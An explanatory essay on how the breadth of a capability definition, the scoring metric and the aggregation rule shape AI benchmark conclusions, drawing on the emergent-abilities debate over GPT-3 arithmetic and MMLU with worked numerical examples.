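# How the grain size of a capability definition changes what AI evaluations conclude

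## What grain size is and how it can change a result

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that researchers give an AI system to find out what it can do. They grade the outputs, combine the grades into a score, and use the score to support a claim about a capability, such as that a model can do mathematics or that it does AI research well enough to call for stricter safeguards. Such a claim depends on how broadly the evaluators define the capability. A test of "mathematics" may cover everything from long division to original research, or only the addition of two-digit numbers. *Grain size* is how much a capability definition covers, from one narrow subskill to a whole domain.

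The same outputs can support different conclusions at different grains. *FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026) tested twelve AI models on 97 scientific tasks in fields such as quantum chemistry and materials analysis. Each task supplies fixed data and asks for a package of results, which may include a report, tables, figures and working code, and a grader marks the package out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex agent software, averaged 87.9 but met every requirement on only 20 of the 97 tasks. The average is useful to a scientist who wants a draft to correct, but one who wants to send the package out unread needs to know how often it meets every requirement.

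Such gaps are common. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests based on research work, every agent scored 21.7 to 35.9 percentage points higher when graders counted separate checks than when they gave all-or-nothing marks. On the tasks they failed, agents still passed an average of 52% to 66% of the checks.

A few terms help describe where such results differ. A *capability* is something a model can do reliably over some range of tasks. A *broad capability* is made up of several narrower abilities, called *subskills*. An *item* is a single question or task in a test. The *metric* is the rule that turns a model's output on an item into a number, for example 1 for an exact match with the right answer and 0 for anything else. The *aggregation rule* combines the scores on the parts into one score. It may be an average or a *conjunction*, which counts a success only if every part succeeds.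 A *threshold crossing* is the point at which a measured capability passes a level set in advance to trigger a conclusion or an action.

### Width, metric and aggregation rule

Evaluators choose how broadly to define the capability, how to score each item, and how to combine the parts. These are separate choices, but people often treat them as a single question of how strict a test is.

Changing only how broadly a capability is defined can change which model comes out ahead. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that places results from many benchmarks on a single scale, along with narrower versions for particular fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167.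 The claim that Astra is the more capable model therefore holds on the general index but not on the software engineering index, which is the one a software company would care about.

When the width of a definition changes, the metric often changes too. Epoch's staff also tested models on the organisation's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, against the standards they apply to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading rubric. Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the successors to those two, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for an employee, although the two successors top the general index. Both the tasks and the grading differ from the index's, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes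 to the models' weaker showing.

A broad capability's name also reveals little about what it covers. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) divides the abilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 subskills, then sorts 15,934 research papers by the subskills they study. In 10 of the 14 domains, a single subskill appears in at least 90% of the domain's papers. Results reported for a domain may therefore depend heavily on one part of it. This is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. Dividing capabilities more finely does not solve the problem, because the domains overlap by design. A model that fails a reasoning task may have reasoned badly, or it may have lost track of a premise, which Fang and colleagues would count under memory or attention.

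The metric determines how each item is scored. Suppose two models both answer 58 when asked for 23 + 34. Exact match gives both a 0. A metric that records the probability each model assigned to 57 may give one 0.4 and the other 0.01, even though the capability is defined just as broadly and the items are combined in the same way.

The same test results can produce very different scores under different aggregation rules. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had models take over tasks that another model had begun, and checked each of 739 tasks against 8, 10 or 17 yes-or-no criteria. A task's score is k/K, where K is the number of criteria and k is the number the model meets. The mean score averages k/K over all tasks, while the pass rate is the share of tasks on which the model meets every criterion (k = K). When GPT-5.4 was given a structured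 summary of the earlier work, its mean score was 92.76 out of 100 and its pass rate was 52.1%.

For another model, Kimi K2, the choice between the two rules changes even the direction of an effect. When Li and colleagues replaced the recent transcript with the structured summary, Kimi K2's mean score fell from 82.78 to 79.45, but its pass rate rose from 27.5% to 36.5%.

How failures cluster explains much of this. If GPT-5.4 had met each criterion independently, at its average rate for that type of task, it would have passed about 49% of the tasks completely, close to the 52.1% it achieved. The same calculation for Kimi K2 gives about 9%, but it actually passed 36.5%. Kimi K2's failures are concentrated in some tasks, so failing a few more tasks badly can lower its mean score even as the number of tasks it passes completely goes up. The share of tasks passed completely therefore can't be calculated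 from the average score and the number of criteria alone.

"All criteria met" is a metric if the evaluator treats the whole task as the item, and an aggregation rule if each criterion is an item. Evaluators can also aggregate repeated attempts at the same task. *APEX-Agents* (2026) ran each agent eight times on each of 480 tasks and reported the chance that a single run meets all criteria, the share of tasks with at least one success in eight runs, the share with eight successes, and the mean percentage of criteria met.

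Averaging also requires a choice of weights. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with the files on a personal computer, weights every subcategory equally so that the most frequent ones do not dominate the score for a broad capability. Li and colleagues weight every task equally, which favours tool-use tasks because there are more of them. Weighting their three task types equally would lower GPT-5.4's mean from 92.8 to 91.2 but would not change the ranking of the six models.

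Changing the scoring rule often affects agents' rankings less than their scores. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of agents on ordinary digital work, an agent passes a task if it scores at least 85% overall and at least 3 out of 5 on every component. The rank correlation between pass rate and mean score is 0.902, but Qwen Code running GPT-6 Sol ranks seventeenth by mean score and eighth by pass rate.

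### Three subskills, worked through

An invented case shows how much the aggregation rule can do by itself. Suppose a broad capability consists of three subskills, and a model's chance of success on each rises with the computing power that went into its training. Let x be the logarithm of that compute. Each subskill follows the same S-shaped curve,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(x − m))),

where m is the point at which the model succeeds half the time. The easy subskill has m = 1, the middle one m = 3 and the hard one m = 5. Each takes about 2.2 units of x to climb from 10% to 90%. Suppose too that success on one subskill is independent of success on the others, so that the probabilities multiply. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃), the average is (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3, and the conjunction is p₁p₂p₃.

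| x | Easy | Middle | Hard | At least one succeeds | Average | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 50.9% | 17.3% | 0.0003% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 50% | 1.8% | 99.1% | 50% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 50% | 99.9997% | 82.7% | 49.1% |

At x = 3, the same model scores 99% on "at least one succeeds", 50% on the average and under 1% on the conjunction. If a policy sets its threshold at 50%, the "at least one succeeds" score reaches it near x = 0.98, the average at x = 3 and the conjunction near x = 5.02. If x is the base-ten logarithm of compute, the last crossing takes roughly ten thousand times as much compute as the first.

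Grain size also changes how quickly the capability appears to improve. The average takes about 4.9 units to rise from 10% to 90%, and the conjunction about 2.1. The average rises steadily throughout, but someone who followed only the conjunction would see almost no progress up to x = 3 and then a steep climb. Researchers describe this pattern as an emergent ability when larger models show it without warning.

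The conjunction's jump is barely steeper than the rise of each subskill. It takes 2.1 units, compared with 2.2 for each subskill alone, because it mostly follows the hard subskill. The average looks slow because the three subskills rise one after another. A conjunction sharpens a curve more when many parts are equally hard. With ten independent subskills that share one value of m, the conjunction climbs from 10% to 90% in 1.6 units and passes 50% about 1.3 units later than each subskill does.

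### What it is for a model to have a capability

Inferring a capability from these scores requires an account of what "the model can do this" means. Harding and Sharadin offer one in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrowing from the philosophy of human abilities. An evaluator starts with what they call an operationalisation construct, which is a way of generating queries together with a success condition for each. For the addition of positive two-digit integers, a query is a pair of numbers and the model succeeds if its output equals their sum. A benchmark fixes one set of such queries and a performance metric that aggregates the results.

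Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions, such as a style of prompt and a method of sampling outputs, in which it reliably succeeds at the task when it "tries" to do it. A model tries, in their sense, when being directed at the task best explains its output, which doesn't imply that it has a will. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but it isn't evidence that the model added the numbers. Their test for such cases is to alter the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the symbol. The evaluator discards the answers that fail this test and measures reliability on the rest.

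The requirement that the model "try" deals with lucky and memorised answers, but it doesn't settle the grain size, because success is reliable only over some range of queries and the evaluator has to choose that range. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who has memorised which vases are genuine Ming and which are forgeries. He can detect forgeries at an auction house that handles only those vases, but he has no general ability to detect them. Harding and Sharadin also acknowledge a problem with very narrow definitions, which is that for some highly specific capabilities every change to the input is relevant, leaving nothing to hold constant in the test for trying.

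Philosophers met the underlying problem in the theory of knowledge. Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe a woman named Smith who looks out of a window, sees a maple and forms the belief that there is a maple tree near the house. The sequence of events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and this sequence belongs to endlessly many types. These include forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, judging from a maple-like leaf shape, which is much more reliable, and identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a window pane), which is generally unreliable.

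A model's correct answer to 23 + 34 is an instance of two-digit addition, of arithmetic, of mathematics and of answering short questions in English. The model may succeed 99% of the time at one of these and 40% of the time at another, and the answer alone doesn't determine which of them is the right description.

Conee and Feldman require any solution to be principled, to give defensible verdicts, and to stay true to the idea that reliability is what justifies a belief. They argue that everyday categories fail this standard because they are too many and too broad. For example, a hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard, but not a belief about the exact number of its leaves. They call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". The philosopher Bishop replies that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the problem. The overview at PhilArchive,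 a repository of philosophy papers, reports no agreement that any answer works.

Unlike reliabilists, evaluators do not need to find the one true type for each answer, because the purpose of the test can determine which type to use. A payroll department, for example, needs to know about sums of money, not about mathematics in general. But evaluators still need a principled reason for their choice. An evaluator who picks the grain after seeing the scores is like someone who claims that horses win races by being of "the suitable type", and decides what is suitable after seeing which horse won. Conee and Feldman use this comparison to criticize unexplained appeals to "the relevant type".

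Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is evidence of a capability only under some theory of what the capability is, and that most evaluations adopt one without saying so. They ask evaluators to state which theory they have chosen. Nearly all evaluations average correct answers, which amounts to using classical test theory. That theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, and every question as equally informative. Item response theory instead estimates a system's hidden ability based on which questions it gets right and how difficult they are. Cognitive diagnostic models specify the skills a system has mastered and the skills each question needs. In an AND version, a correct answer requires all of the question's skills, while in an OR version any one is enough, as when a problem has several routes to a solution. Two further families of models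 account for dependencies between skills and for the time or computation a system spends.

Jo and Wilson then applied four of these theories to the results of seven open language models on eight tasks. Plain accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models the same way, but they differed on the level of ability. One Qwen model, for example, was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task because the questions were easier. The estimates for social reasoning show the effect of grain size more directly. In the diagnostic model, poor results on a film-recommendation task could only count as weak social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson analysed the same answers with a statistical model that also included a separate skill for world knowledge, part of the failure counted as weak world knowledge instead, and the estimates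 for social reasoning rose markedly.

The researchers chose one of many possible ways to map tasks to skills, so the experiment cannot show that the finer version is correct. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record what a higher score means, what structure they assume among the tasks, which sources of variation they hold fixed, and whether the conclusion survives under another plausible theory. They do not say that any theory is best. They consider an objection that benchmarks are engineering tools for quick iteration and need no theory. This objection is reasonable when an engineer is choosing between two training runs, but much weaker when someone uses the same score to claim that a model has crossed a safety threshold.

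### The price of splitting

A broad score that mixes unlike things can be split into subskills, but each subskill then has fewer items, so its score is less precise. The standard error of an accuracy p on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, it is 1.6 percentage points on a 1,000-item test and 11 points on a 20-item subskill, where a rough 95% interval runs from 28% to 72%. The wording of the questions can add further error.

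The starkest contrast in *FrontierChallenge* is in its electrochemistry group, where the best average score was 94.9 and the best pass rate was 0%. But the group has only six tasks, so an agent that fully completed 39% of such tasks in the long run would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing none of them.

Splitting a capability into subskills also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose 1,000 items are divided into 50 subskills of 20 items each, and two models both have a true accuracy of 50% on every subskill. On any one subskill, the second model has about a 4% chance of beating the first by 30 points or more. The chance of at least one such false jump across all 50 is about 87%, so an analyst who reports only the most striking subskill will usually have one to report. This is the problem of multiple comparisons. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence from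 each subskill. Here, the analyst would have to ignore any gain below 55 points to hold the overall risk of a false jump to 5%. Choosing the subskill before looking at the results removes most of the need for this correction, and using more items per subskill reduces the noise.

How much a split can reveal depends partly on how strongly performance on the parts is correlated. Psychologists found long ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise this pattern with a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. Jo and Wilson note recent work that suggests a similar factor for language models. If one exists, a broad score is a good guide to which models are stronger, but grain size can still matter. In the example of the three subskills, a single quantity, x, determines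 performance on all three, so any model that is better at one is better at all of them, yet the threshold crossings are still four units apart.

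## Arithmetic in GPT-3: whole answers or single digits

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and the trend across the smaller models doesn't predict it. One of the paper's first examples was arithmetic in GPT-3, a family of eight language models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

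The arithmetic test came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. It mixed addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers with multiplication of two-digit numbers. Each prompt included two worked examples before the question. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. The first to do clearly better had 13 billion parameters and took about 2×10²² operations to train. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but their scores rose at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

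### A different date for each length of sum

Wei and colleagues also listed the scale at which each emergent ability first appeared, and they split arithmetic by the length of the numbers. Three-digit addition and subtraction appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, while the four- and five-digit versions appeared only at 175 billion, with almost 14 times as much training compute. The scale at which GPT-3 "learned to add" therefore already depended on the grain size.

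Wei and colleagues found different patterns for other versions of arithmetic when they sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by how performance changed with scale. "Simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, while "modified arithmetic" was emergent in GPT-3 or LaMDA. No model beat chance on "multistep arithmetic". A task called just "arithmetic" emerged at 1 billion parameters, a pattern that fitted none of their main categories.

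*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a paper on an openly available language model, gives a finer breakdown and also tests four sizes of GPT-3. These models answered without worked examples.

| Task | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 0.6% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 76.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 34.2% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

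All three rows are nearly flat until the largest model, but only the first reaches a level most people would call being able to add.

The conclusion also depends on the accuracy cut-off. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites earlier results for three-digit addition of about 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The ability first appears at 13 billion parameters if the cut-off is 8%, but somewhere between 13 and 175 billion if it is 50%. The results can't narrow that range because GPT-3 had no model between those sizes.

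### From steady tokens to sudden sums

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that such jumps come from the metric. Language models write in tokens, chunks of text such as a short word or a few digits. Schaeffer and colleagues started from the per-token loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Researchers had often found that this loss falls smoothly as models grow, following a power law. For a model with N parameters,

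loss(N) = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that the right answer is L tokens long and the test uses exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right (or every digit, if each digit is a token). If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of success is about p^L. Schaeffer and colleagues compared exact match with *token edit distance*, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the model's output. Its expected value is about L(1 − p), roughly the sum of the errors on the individual tokens. For a five-token answer, the two metrics have the following values.

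| Chance of getting each token right | Per-token loss | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

A model that gets half its tokens right looks as if it can't do the task at all under exact match. If token errors are independent and per-token accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 0.5 to 0.05, while exact match rises by 36 percentage points.

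Because p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α), a model needs L^(1/|α|) times as many parameters to do as well on L tokens as a smaller model does on one. With an illustrative α of −0.5, five tokens would take 25 times as many parameters. On a logarithmic axis, the curve for five tokens is the curve for one token moved to the right, and it is no steeper. This differs from the S-shaped curves of the earlier invented example, where requiring many equally hard parts did make the climb steeper. The longer answer looks more sudden here because the tested models fall on the flat beginning of its curve, while the same models are already well into the climb for a single token. Requiring every token to be correct therefore mainly changes when models cross the threshold, which fits the later date that Wei and colleagues gave for longer sums.

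Small tests make the flat part look even flatter. A model with p = 0.2 would get a five-token answer right about once in 3,000 tries, so it would almost always score zero on a test of 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues named small tests as a second cause of apparent emergence, and the small number of large models tested as a third.

### The tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the explanation on GPT-3. They had four sizes of the model multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers by both exact match and edit distance. Exact match showed the familiar jump when the answers were four or five tokens long, while edit distance improved gradually with model size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with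 the length of the answer.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. BIG-Bench had 39 preferred metrics, and the emergent abilities that Wei had marked by hand appeared under only four of them. Two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, since a metric used for most tasks would account for most of the jumps even if it caused none. Changing the metric on the same task is a more direct test. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks, and the jumps disappeared.

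In their last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to label handwritten characters, and accuracy on single images rose steadily with size. When they gave credit only if a network labelled every image in a set correctly, an "emergent" ability appeared. This shows that requiring several correct answers at once can produce a jump, but not that it did so in any particular language model. They wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

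### Is a correct digit part of a sum?

The reinterpretation of GPT-3's results depends on what partial credit measures. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 is only one edit away from the correct one, but it is off by 7,000. Conversely, 9999 is off by only one from 10000 but shares no digit with it. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to the critics, Wei objected that any scheme of partial credit for sums would be arbitrary. On this view, a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is just wrong.

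The sum that Berti and colleagues use also shows that a digit score can miss a failure to carry. A program that adds each column separately and never carries would answer 9614, with two of the four digits right. On random four-digit numbers, it gets about 64% of the last four digits right and about 7% of whole answers. Adding single columns is a subskill of addition, but the digit score gives little sign that the program cannot carry. GPT-3's wrong answers also often left out a carried 1.

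GPT-3 also probably did not add digit by digit. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, pointed out that its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, does not split numbers into single digits. When they put separators between the digits in the examples and questions, a version of GPT-3 that could add ordinary numbers failed at the same sums. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) reports that GPT-2, a smaller model, became highly accurate on four- and five-digit problems after further training on numbers split into digits, while giving GPT-3 split numbers in its prompt made it worse. Digits may therefore be natural parts of the task for one model and not for another, and for GPT-3 the L in p^L is the number of tokens, not digits.

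The results by length give another reason for caution. The largest GPT-3 model in the table above got 76.9% of two-digit sums right. Nearly all of these sums have answers of two or three digits, so if the model got each digit right independently and with a fixed probability, that probability would be at least about 0.88. Five-digit sums have answers of five or six digits, so the model should then have got at least 45% of them right, but it got 0.6%. Either each digit of a long sum was harder, or the errors depended on one another. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors are not independent, and their formula allows the per-digit probability to vary with length. But nobody could have calculated GPT-3's accuracy on long sums by taking a per-digit probability from short sums and raising it to a higher power.

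The finding that smaller models sometimes got whole sums right still stands, but there is disagreement about how to graph it. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted these accuracies on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1% to 10% looks as large as one from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues object that going from below 10% to nearly 100% is a very large jump for anyone using the model. Both descriptions are correct. The logarithmic plot better shows whether small models were improving, while a linear plot is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a model's answers.

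### Jumps that no conjunction explains

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the dispute in 2022, when they warned that scoring by exact match could make a gradual build-up of small improvements look like emergence. They did not think this was a complete explanation, because performance also jumped on many classification tasks. When a model only has to choose one of four options, for example, there is no long answer in which errors could accumulate.

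Schaeffer and colleagues attributed those jumps to the multiple-choice grade metric. A model could raise the probability of the right option from 10% to 24% and still score 0 because it gave another option a higher probability. For LaMDA, they replaced this metric with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. The evidence was thin, since Berti and colleagues count only three LaMDA tasks in the comparison, and on one of them the original metric had shown no emergence either.

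A gradually improving Brier score can also mislead. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one randomly chosen option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the subject.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made this chance level central to their analysis. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions. They ordered the models by pretraining loss, the average per-token loss on the training text, rather than by size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

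On eight of the 12 sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), C-Eval (a similar Chinese exam), and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability the model gave to the right option, and both still showed a turning point. The Brier score had been falling earlier, but it was no better than 0.75 until the loss crossed the threshold.

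This counters the claim that continuous metrics always remove the effect, at least for these exams. It is weaker evidence about GPT-3's arithmetic, which the check with continuous metrics did not cover. Du and colleagues also did not find a sudden jump, since scores rose gradually once they were above chance. Even with continuous metrics, though, scores stayed flat before the rise and gave no warning of it. A flat average can still hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions.

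The early evidence on arithmetic under softer metrics was mixed. Wei and colleagues found that LaMDA's loss on modified arithmetic improved even while nearly every answer was wrong, then improved faster when correct answers appeared. On several other tasks, scores still jumped under metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure the overlap between a model's text and a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with simulations in which both metrics change sharply after a small change in the error rate, so partial credit alone does not make a metric smooth.

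*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that neither side had proposed. At each of several sizes, the researchers trained 200 small models to add numbers, varying only the random seed, which determines such things as a model's starting parameters. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the random seeds.

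The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token of each answer. This metric has no all-or-nothing threshold, but a single bad digit still determines an answer's score. Their MMLU experiments, in which they partly reset and retrained small Qwen models, give stronger evidence that the split is real, because the runs still formed separate groups under ordinary loss.

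*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends the finding to changes during training. It examines Pythia, a set of small language models with ten random seeds per size. Some abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to for the task, and the timing varied with the seed.

Averaging can also make performance look smooth across large populations of models. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of thousands of models from a public leaderboard in which none of 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size. This result does not rule out jumps in individual models, because if each model acquires an ability abruptly but at a different size, the average over many of them will rise gradually.

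### What the evidence supports

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that GPT-3's answers to sums improved gradually with model size when each token counted separately, and that some models that had seemed unable to add were occasionally right. The published jump is therefore weak evidence that anything changed abruptly inside the model at 13 billion parameters. The rescoring does not undermine Wei and colleagues' practical finding that the smaller models could not add reliably enough to be useful, and that their exact-match scores gave little indication of when a larger model would.

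Wei proposed a fair test of how much the smooth metric matters, which is whether it helps predict the metric people care about. A forecaster would measure the per-token loss in small models, extend the trend to a larger one and convert the result into a predicted rate of correct sums. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the Stanford group had not explained how to tell in advance which metrics would show a jump. If success also varies with the random seed, as it did for Zhao and colleagues' adding models, even a good forecast for a single training run would have to be a probability.

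*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. Determining which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the underlying mechanism is still an open problem. For GPT-3's arithmetic, the choice of metric explains much of the original graph.

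## MMLU split by difficulty: opposite trends inside a flat average

MMLU is an exam of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school mathematics to professional law. A model that guesses among the four options gets about 25%. The average score was one of the better examples of an emergent ability, because Du and colleagues still found the jump after changing the metric. They suspected that scores had stayed flat at first because the questions were hard.

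Splitting the exam by subject does little to explain the jump. Wei and colleagues sorted the 57 subjects into humanities, social science, STEM and "other", and plotted each group for Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind language model families. All four curves had a similar shape, although social science and the humanities jumped most and STEM least. Each group mixes easy and hard questions, so its average hides any difference between them.

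Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, split MMLU by difficulty instead. They tested 56 models and sorted the questions into ten groups of about 1,400 by how well the smaller models did on them. They scored each answer with a version of the Brier score, so a model's score could rise or fall even when it picked the same option.

As training compute increased, models first got worse on hard questions and then better, in a U-shaped curve. On easy questions they improved, got worse and then improved again. The average stayed flat while gains in one group offset losses in the other, and it rose sharply once models began improving again on easy questions.

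One MMLU question that Wu and Lo discuss shows how a larger model can do worse than a smaller one. It asks which way heat "doesn't" flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is that heat doesn't flow from cold to hot without external energy. A model that knows some physics but overlooks the word "doesn't" will choose the hot-to-cold option. The scores might look like this, using invented probabilities.

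| Model | Right option | Hot-to-cold option | Each of the other two | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows no physics | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Knows the physics, misses "doesn't" | 10% | 70% | 10% | 1.32 |
| Knows the physics, reads the question correctly | 80% | 10% | 5% | 0.055 |

The second model has learned something true about heat, but this lowers its score on this question. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that it knew less physics than the first model. Answering this question requires at least two subskills, knowing the law and handling the negation, and a model that has only learned the law scores worse than one with neither subskill.

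### Forecasting the jump from smaller models

Wu and Lo used the split to forecast the jump, with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich. Using only the models below the jump, they fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, each relating the continuous score to training compute. They extended both curves to larger amounts of compute and averaged them, so the forecast lies between the two like the filling of a sandwich. They then converted the forecast score into accuracy, the number people quote for MMLU.

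In Wu and Lo's tests, Slice-and-Sandwich anticipated the rise on MMLU better than a sigmoid, a single S-shaped curve fitted to the whole exam. A sigmoid has a lower level, an upper level, a midpoint and a steepness, and models that all score about 25% determine only the lower level. A curve that starts to rise just beyond the largest of these models would fit their scores as well as one that starts to rise at a thousand times the compute. The easy group is more informative because its decline slows and reverses before the average moves.

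The split doesn't add information by itself, though. If a forecaster divides the questions into two halves and fits each with a polynomial of the same degree by least squares, the average of the two fits is identical to a single fit to the overall average. The split can help only if the two groups get curves of different shapes, or if the forecaster leaves some questions out. The curve for the easy questions has to turn twice and the curve for the hard questions only once, so the forecaster needs to know this before the jump happens. Wu and Lo worked with existing models, and the location of the jump was known, so forecasting an unreleased model would be a harder test.

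### Sorting can create the trends

The cancellation is weaker evidence than it looks. The ten groups make up the whole exam, so their average is always the overall average. If that average is flat and one group improves, the others must get worse on average. This would be true of any split, including a random one. Only the size of the movements and the way they vary with difficulty need explaining.

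Regression toward the mean may be part of the explanation, because Wu and Lo measured difficulty with the smaller models' scores and then plotted the trend for those same models. A question can land in the "hard" group because it is hard, or because several of these models happened to favour the wrong option. Such chance errors shouldn't carry over to other models. Sampling error within groups is a separate issue, and it is small because each group has about 1,400 questions.

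An invented example shows the effect of sorting alone. Suppose all questions are equally hard, and each model gives the right option a probability of 25% plus an independent, normally distributed error. The standard deviation of the errors is 1 percentage point for the smallest model, 5 for a middle model and 10 for a larger one. The smallest model's errors are small because it spreads its probability almost evenly across the options. An analyst ranks the questions by the average probability these three models give the right option, takes the top and bottom tenth, and then adds a still larger model that was not used in the ranking.

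| Average probability on the right option | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model used in the ranking | Larger model, not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Easiest" tenth | 25.2% | 28.9% | 40.6% | 25% |
| "Hardest" tenth | 24.8% | 21.1% | 9.4% | 25% |
| All questions | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The "hard" questions follow a U-shaped curve and the "easy" ones an inverted U, even though all the questions are equally difficult. The most confident model has the most influence on the ranking, so its lucky and unlucky answers determine which questions are labeled easy or hard.

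Sorting probably does not explain everything. In Wu and Lo's results, performance on the easy questions begins to decline below the jump, among models whose results helped define which questions were easy. Sorting would not produce that decline if the models' errors were independent. It could if the mid-sized models shared mistakes that the larger ones did not make, because those mistakes would then dominate the ranking. But sorting cannot produce the final rise in both groups, since it leaves the overall average unchanged.

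This objection is an inference from how Wu and Lo formed the groups, not the result of a replication. An analyst could easily test it by ranking the questions by difficulty with one set of models and plotting the trend for another set, preferably from different developers, since related models tend to make the same mistakes.

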